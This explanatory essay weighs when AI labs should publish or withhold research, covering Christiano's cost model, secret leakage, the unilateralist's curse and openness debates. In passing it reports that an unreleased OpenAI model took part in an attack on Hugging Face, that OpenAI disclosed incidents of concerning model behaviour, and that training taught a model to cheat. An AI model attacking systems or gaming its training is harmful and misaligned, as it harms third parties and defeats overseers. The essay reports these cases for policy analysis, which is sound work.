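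Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that developers now reveal less about their strongest models than about weaker ones, and very little about how they train them, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). But the companies also volunteer some information they could easily keep secret, and Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes two such disclosures from September 2026. Anthropic said that Claude now "leads" 26% of its research and development, and OpenAI reported six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. The public and regulators learn something about the risks from these disclosures, while competitors learn how far Anthropic has got with automating research but not how to do it.

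### Results from a model nobody else can use

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

OpenAI withheld its training method, but this did less harm than such secrecy usually does. Readers of an ordinary machine-learning paper need the code to verify its results, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that generated it. The manuscripts could therefore still advance mathematics.

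Like the announcement of o1, the release shows rival developers that a goal can be reached but not how to reach it. It also omits how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Axios, says some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The staff and outside researchers are debating whether to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it, but the model itself can still cause harm, as an unreleased OpenAI model already had when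 it took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The same article, which is partisan, also reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits on AI progress and published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies normally keep such figures private. OpenAI hoped that sharing them would help the field agree to the limits, so it needed its competitors to read them.

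### Telling safety from commercial advantage

Several of these cases have more than one plausible motive:

| What the organisation held back | Reason given | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research, from 2018 | Possible help to capabilities, and researchers' time | Freedom from having to justify projects |
| The full GPT-2, in 2019 | Disinformation and spam | Publicity, according to critics |
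| Google DeepMind papers, reported in 2025 | The company's lead over competitors, according to staff | Protecting Gemini's reputation |
| Anthropic's Mythos model, in April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Scarce computing power, and making the model harder to copy |

Mythos is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic limited the model to a small group of partners because, in the company's tests, it could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Unlike most restrictions, this one gained time for a clear purpose, which was to let the partners use the model to repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

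But iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the model was expensive to run when Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand. Limiting access also makes distillation harder. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. The article reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been sharing what they know about preventing this. So even competitors can share information within a trusted group when they all stand to gain.

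The content of withheld papers can help show why a company withheld them. A paper showing that Gemini does worse than a rival model doesn't explain how to build a stronger one, so fear of speeding up capabilities can't explain why DeepMind would block it. DeepMind also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' models, including OpenAI's. According to ITdaily, the company wanted to avoid seeming hostile, although such papers could also help attackers, which would be a reason for caution.

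Outside evaluators are supposed to give the public a view that doesn't depend on the company, but companies can also restrict what these evaluators publish. РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by Reuters in October 2026, says Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of new evaluators. OpenAI says it doesn't demand full control of the text but usually removes confidential information. OpenAI's edits to a report on the Hugging Face attack changed its structure, tone and emphasis, although the researchers said the main conclusions remained. Trade secrets and evidence of danger are often the same information. For example, explaining how training taught a model to cheat requires describing the training, which may be a trade secret.

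Whittlestone and Ovadya propose established procedures and institutions for deciding what to publish, so that a laboratory can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. Conjecture's requirement that trusted outsiders approve a release is a small step in this direction, but nobody outside the company reviews a decision to keep something secret.

### How long secrets last

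All these rules depend on people keeping quiet. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris tries to estimate how much the large AI companies manage to keep from outsiders. He heads Redwood Research, a safety organisation that often works with staff at these companies. He guesses that the information from a job at a leading company would be as useful to him as learning now what he would otherwise know in two and a half months. The median view among company staff he asked was similar.

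This is an informal estimate by a well-connected person about information that helps with safety. A small developer without friends at OpenAI would be further behind. Still, the estimate suggests that many secrets don't last long. Shlegeris often hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him things that look like leaks of important commercial information.

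If keeping a result internal delays rivals by only two and a half months, it slows the field very little. Withholding a result that accounts for 5% of progress, about as much as Chinchilla, would slow the field by 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 months, or less than four days.

The more people know a secret, the sooner it is likely to leak. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of revealing it in any month. With five insiders, the secret lasts about 20 months on average. With 100, it lasts less than two. A small team can keep an idea to itself for years, but far more people know the method a company uses to train its main model, and some of them will change employers.

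Some secrets last much longer than average. OpenAI had an early form of o1 by November 2023, when rumours of a project called Q* reached the press, and released a version ten months later. DeepSeek matched it four months after that. News that OpenAI had found something promising therefore spread quickly, but the method stayed private for perhaps a year. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the approach.

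Companies can also keep the same finding secret without knowing that their rivals have it too. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the main lesson of the Chinchilla paper before DeepMind published it. If so, the paper saved two of DeepMind's most important rivals almost no time, and the speed-up from publication came from everybody else.

Shlegeris expects leaks to matter less if one company's AI systems start to speed up its research and it pulls far ahead. The company would then be under less pressure to release its models, and the gossip might stop. Some information would still come out, because California requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

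One of his examples is a negative result. He thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning that trains models on tasks with many steps would not by itself bring massive gains. A competitor that knew this could have avoided overinvesting in the approach. The finding has since become fairly visible to everyone, but only after OpenAI had enjoyed a long lead.

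In some ways, news of a failure leaks more easily than a working method. A researcher can mention over lunch that "we tried that at full scale and it didn't work", or take that knowledge to a new job without copying a file. The listener may also trust a friend's account more than a paper by strangers, because the friend can say how hard the team tried. Large companies may therefore already know about many of each other's expensive failures, while academics and small safety teams do not.

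A failed idea never appears in a product, so nothing forces a laboratory to reveal it. It can stay private permanently if the few people who know about it never mention it.

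## How to weigh a single publication

Under a rule like MIRI's, the honesty team would have to argue for publishing its failure, and somebody would have to judge the argument. The write-up would help some safety researchers and some capabilities researchers, so the judge needs a common scale for the two kinds of help. Christiano suggested one in 2023, in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a forum post from people at Conjecture. The post argues that even small contributions to capabilities do serious harm because progress builds on itself. Christiano replied that the argument would need numbers to be useful.

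### Christiano's estimate for the whole field

His model has three numbers:

- **A** is the number of researchers who work on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- **B** is how much those researchers advance capabilities as a side effect, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
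- **C** is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

If A and B are both 10%, the side effects of safety research make capabilities move 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% faster. A hundred months of safety research would then bring capabilities forward by one month. With C at 10, that one month does as much harm as ten months of safety research do good, so the side effects cost 10% of the value of the research:

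**harm from side effects ÷ value of safety research ≈ A × B × C**

C would be 1 if all that mattered was whether safety research finished before the dangerous system arrived, because finishing the research a month sooner would cancel out the system arriving a month sooner. But when the system arrives a month sooner, governments also lose a month of lawmaking and companies lose a month of strengthening their defences. Christiano's estimate of 10 rests on the assumption that about ten kinds of preparation matter as much as safety research. He expected C to rise as more of the world began to prepare, so by his reasoning it should be higher now than in 2023.

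He thought the simple model still overstated the harm, because capabilities research is only part of what brings advanced AI closer. He put its share below 30%, with the rest coming from things like better chips and experience with products. His own estimate of the harm was nearer 1% of the value of safety research. He also warned that avoiding 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety research by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

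Christiano thought B was the most interesting disagreement. Other people in the safety community seemed to put it at about 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. With C at 10, the cost of the side effects, as a share of the value of safety research, would be:

| B | If A is 1% | If A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

A value of 100% in the table means that the side effects cancel all the good that safety research does. If B were 1,000%, safety researchers would advance capabilities ten times as much by accident as they would on purpose. The known cases don't support a value that high for ordinary papers. Even Hyena, which built on interpretability research, would have moved the field forward by less than two days if it had arrived six months early.

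The Conjecture post's argument about progress building on itself is weaker than it sounds. Suppose capabilities double every year and a paper raises them by 1%. Every later level of capability then arrives about five days sooner, and this lead doesn't grow over time. A critic in the comments pointed out that the "small" early step in the post's graph equaled a third or a half of all the time left before catastrophe. Conjecture replied that an early discovery also attracts investment, which then grows. This may be true of a product like ChatGPT, but a report of a failed experiment is unlikely to attract investors.

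### Greenblatt's comparison

Greenblatt estimated that capabilities work would gain at most 10% if every safety researcher switched to it. This limit assumes that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that both groups are equally able. He compared it with a hypothetical 50% loss of progress in safety research if safety researchers stopped publishing.

The 50% of safety research lost by not publishing can't be compared directly with the speed-up of at most 10% that this prevents, because the two percentages measure different things. With C at 10, speeding up capabilities by 10% would do as much harm as losing all safety research, so Greenblatt's limit alone can't justify publishing. His argument also needs a low B. If B is 10%, the actual speed-up is 1%, which is as bad as losing 10% of safety research. Publishing is then better if silence would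 slow safety research by more than 10%.

Nobody has measured how much not publishing would slow safety research. Greenblatt only supposed a 50% slowdown, and a 5% slowdown would reverse the result. Not publishing wouldn't remove all the side effects, though, since a company can still use its own unpublished safety research in its products.

The assumption of equal ability could also be wrong. If safety researchers would be three times as productive at capabilities work as the people now doing it, the limit rises from 10% to 30%. Greenblatt accepted that safety research could speed up capabilities a lot if it improved products more than product-focused research does, but he doubted that it did.

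A bigger problem for the team is that these figures are averages. Suppose 1,000 safety papers a year together speed up capabilities by 1%, or 3.7 days. The average is about five minutes per paper, whether all of them contribute equally or one paper causes the full 3.7 days and the other 999 have no effect. The team therefore can't use the average to work out which kind of paper it has written.

### Using the model for one paper

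*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, adapts Christiano's model to a single publication. Authors would estimate how many people will use their paper for safety and how many for capabilities, and what each group will gain from it. The post's author admits that hard numbers are nearly impossible to get, and later withdrew much of the advice, saying that a newcomer couldn't judge how dangerous a result was and that fear of helping capabilities had held back their own research.

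As Nanda advised, beginners mostly don't need to worry about whether their papers will speed up AI capabilities, but more experienced researchers still have to decide whether to publish each one. Rough estimates can help them if they look for the number that would change their decision.

The next two examples use invented numbers. Suppose there are 10 safety teams and 100 capabilities teams, all the same size. A year of safety research is then 120 team-months, and a year of capabilities research is 1,200.

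**A failed safety method.** Publishing the failure saves three safety teams two months each. That is 6 team-months, or 5% of a year's safety research. It also saves one capabilities team two months, or 0.17% of a year's capabilities research. Publishing does more good than harm if:

**safety gain > C × capabilities gain**

Here that means 5% > C × 0.17%, so withholding the report is right only if C is above 30. Christiano's 10 would favour publishing. The threshold moves if one of the assumptions changes:

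| Change to the example | Withholding is right if C is above |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Writing the report takes the authors three weeks | 27 |
| The capabilities team would have given up after three weeks anyway | 87 |
| Only one safety team would have tried the method | 10 |
| Three capabilities teams would have tried it | 10 |
| Ten capabilities teams would have tried it | 3 |

The decision depends mostly on how many teams of each kind would have tried the method. The chance that readers believe the report matters much less, because doubt reduces both gains. If everyone is half as likely to believe it, the threshold stays at 30.

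The honesty team's failure is a harder case than this example, because companies also want models that don't bluff. With C at 10 and three safety teams helped, publishing does net harm if more than three of the 100 capabilities teams would have spent two months on the method. So the team should ask whether product developers were likely to try penalising confident mistakes, and whether the big ones have already done so. If the team knows which safety teams would benefit, it could send them the report privately and keep most of the benefit of publishing.

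Now suppose a team tried to make training cheaper and failed. Publishing a report of the failure saves 20 capabilities teams two months each, or 3.3% of a year's capabilities research. It saves safety teams no time, so the decision depends on whether C is positive, not on how large it is. Anyone who agrees with Leake that even a small net harm counts should withhold the report, while anyone who wants faster AI should publish it.

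Some benefit to safety teams wouldn't easily change this. If all ten teams also saved two months, the safety gain would be 16.7%, and withholding would still be right whenever C was above 5.

The 3.3% comes to 12 days only if the teams turn all the time they save into progress. The real figure is lower if they are waiting for chips or duplicating each other's work, or if the 20 teams include large developers that have already heard about the failure from friends.

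### When any one person can publish

Estimates like these contain large errors, and the errors do more damage when several people hold the same result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If four people know a dangerous result and three decide to keep it quiet, the fourth can still post it. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

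In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of acting plus a random error. Suppose the true value of publishing is −1 and the typical error is 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing would do good. With *N* people, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is:

**1 − 0.84ᴺ**

This is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

One remedy is for each person to be more cautious as the group grows. In a version of the model where good and bad ideas are equally common, members of a group of two should publish only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and members of a group of four only if it is above 1. The group could also vote. If the members can't talk to each other, each could consider what a majority would decide.

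The curse also works in reverse when one person can block something. For example, Conjecture's rule for opening up secret projects leaves the decision to the most worried person. If sharing a result has a true value of +1 and five people must approve it, the chance that at least one wrongly objects is 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by ignoring everyone else. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, but they accept that extra caution can make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act. Researchers already seem too reluctant to publish failed experiments. Most go unpublished, so the risk that one over-optimistic person will release a result is smaller than for an exciting new method.

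When several groups have the same result, each may also reason that another will publish it soon, so its own decision makes no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should ignore this excuse and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, the result comes out even if all ten would prefer to keep it secret. But if a group knows the others will publish regardless of what it does, it can't delay the result by withholding it.

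### Which developers gain the time

Christiano's model also treats everyone working on capabilities as one group. Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that who catches up matters more than how fast the field moves. He expected a little more openness to change the speed of AI development only modestly, but thought it could greatly narrow the gap between the leading developers.

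Suppose a developer has finished a very advanced system, needs six more months to make it safe, and is eight months ahead of its nearest rival. It can do the safety work and still be first. If someone then publishes a result that the developer already knew, and this saves the rival three months, the lead falls to five months. The developer must either skip part of the safety work or let the rival overtake it. Since the publication doesn't speed up the leader, the most advanced system arrives on the same date as it would have otherwise. An estimate based only on that date would show no harm from the publication.

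A small lead also discourages safety measures that make a system perform worse. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind. As more developers get close to the leader, it becomes more likely that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom thought early openness might do little harm in this respect, because the information would have spread by the final stage anyway. That argument gets weaker as advanced AI gets closer. He also thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Like Chan, he suspected that criticism from others helps safety research more than capabilities research.

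Withholding one paper may do little to protect a lead, though. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 gained it at most about four months, which would be too short for Bostrom's six months of safety work. A lead depends on many publications, leaks and independent discoveries, so protecting it is a stronger reason for a general policy of withholding research than for withholding one paper.

### When some readers want to do harm

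The harm discussed so far comes from developers who build advanced AI too soon. A paper can also help people who want to use AI to hurt others, and it may help their targets defend themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe say the balance depends on whether each side would have learned the same thing anyway, whether it can use the knowledge, and whether a good defence exists.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a fix can reach everyone over the internet within weeks. Many weaknesses that AI can exploit have no such fix. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software update cannot change. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to help attackers more in AI than in computer security.

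A defence can also help attackers. The researchers who built Grover, a system for writing and detecting fake news, found that throwing out the fake articles their detector caught left ones that were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". They are capable enough to use the result but not to discover it themselves. Different parts of a release help different people:

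- An important insight helps skilled groups that just missed finding it.
- Code helps people who couldn't write it from a description.
- A trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

The same reasoning applies to a failed training trick, even when nobody wants to do harm. The largest developers may already know that it fails, and a hobbyist would never have tried it. Publishing the failure saves the most time for the developers in between, who may be trying to catch up with the leader.

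The honesty team's report carries little risk of deliberate misuse. Nobody relies on the team's method for protection yet, so an attacker gains nothing from learning that it failed. If a company were already using the method, attackers would learn from the same report that the protection was weak, and the team would have good reason to warn the company before publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to judge a whole line of work instead of a single paper. One objection to withholding GPT-2 was that people couldn't easily steer what it wrote, which made it a poor tool for disinformation. Later models soon began to be easier to steer. A failure report can similarly look harmless if its authors consider only the failed version and not what a reader might do after learning why it failed.

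### If faster AI would be good

All the arguments for withholding research assume that C is positive. People who think C is small or even negative would also find the failed training trick an easy case, but they would publish it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would cure diseases and reverse ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when:

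**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result comes from comparing building superintelligence at once with never building it. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and falls slowly.

His figures also roughly show when C would be negative for someone who shares this view. About 170,000 people die every day, or 5 million a month, which is roughly one in 1,600 people alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths, waiting a month saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points. A year's delay that lowered the chance from 10% to 9% would therefore save lives overall and make C positive, but one that lowered it only to 9.5% would make C negative.

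The calculation leaves out future generations. Anyone who counts them would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent all their lives. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said the narrower view might be part of a better one, but that he was not arguing it was correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

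Someone can also count future generations and still want faster AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Barnett sees no good reason to value human preferences above those of AI systems. If he is right, a future in which AI systems replaced us might not be the total loss that most arguments for caution assume. He considers the benefits of AI comparable in size to the possible harm from existential risks. Most people worried about AI would reject his view that human preferences deserve no priority, and would therefore reject much of the reason for a low C.

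Christiano also reached a C near zero, but for a different reason. Speeding up AI by a year now might bring the dangerous system forward by only half a year, because building chips and training staff take time. If a year close to the danger is worth twice as much as a year now, the half-year gained later makes up for the year lost now. He thought this might have justified faster progress before GPT-3, but that by 2023 faster progress was probably doing net harm.

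People who disagree about C can still agree about many publications. In the first example, everyone whose C is below 30 should publish the failed safety method. That includes people who want AI to go faster and people who think speeding up AI by a month does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good.

Someone who wants faster AI may not want more openness. For many cases in his 2026 model, Bostrom recommends developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. His argument against openness in 2017 was that a leader with a rival close behind may be unable to pause.

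### If secrecy gives a few people too much power

Another objection to withholding research is that it lets a small group control advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of this. A company that keeps its methods secret and builds a system much more powerful than anyone else's could decide what the system values and who benefits. Someone who considers this the main danger might welcome a paper that helps other developers catch up, even if it speeds up the whole field slightly.

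Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep all the benefits. But publishing methods doesn't spread power evenly, because when everyone knows the same methods, the developers with the most chips and data have the advantage. Those are mostly rich companies and governments.

Some people who fear secrecy also want to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work. The group wants several companies in several countries to advance slowly instead of racing in secret.

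This much openness would normally help slower developers catch up and leave the leader less time for safety work. The plan tries to avoid that through an international agreement that includes a slowdown the United States and China could verify. If the agreement held, a leader could pause without being overtaken, and publishing a training method would do less harm because rivals would have promised not to race ahead with it. No such agreement exists yet, so rivals are free to use a training method published today to race ahead.
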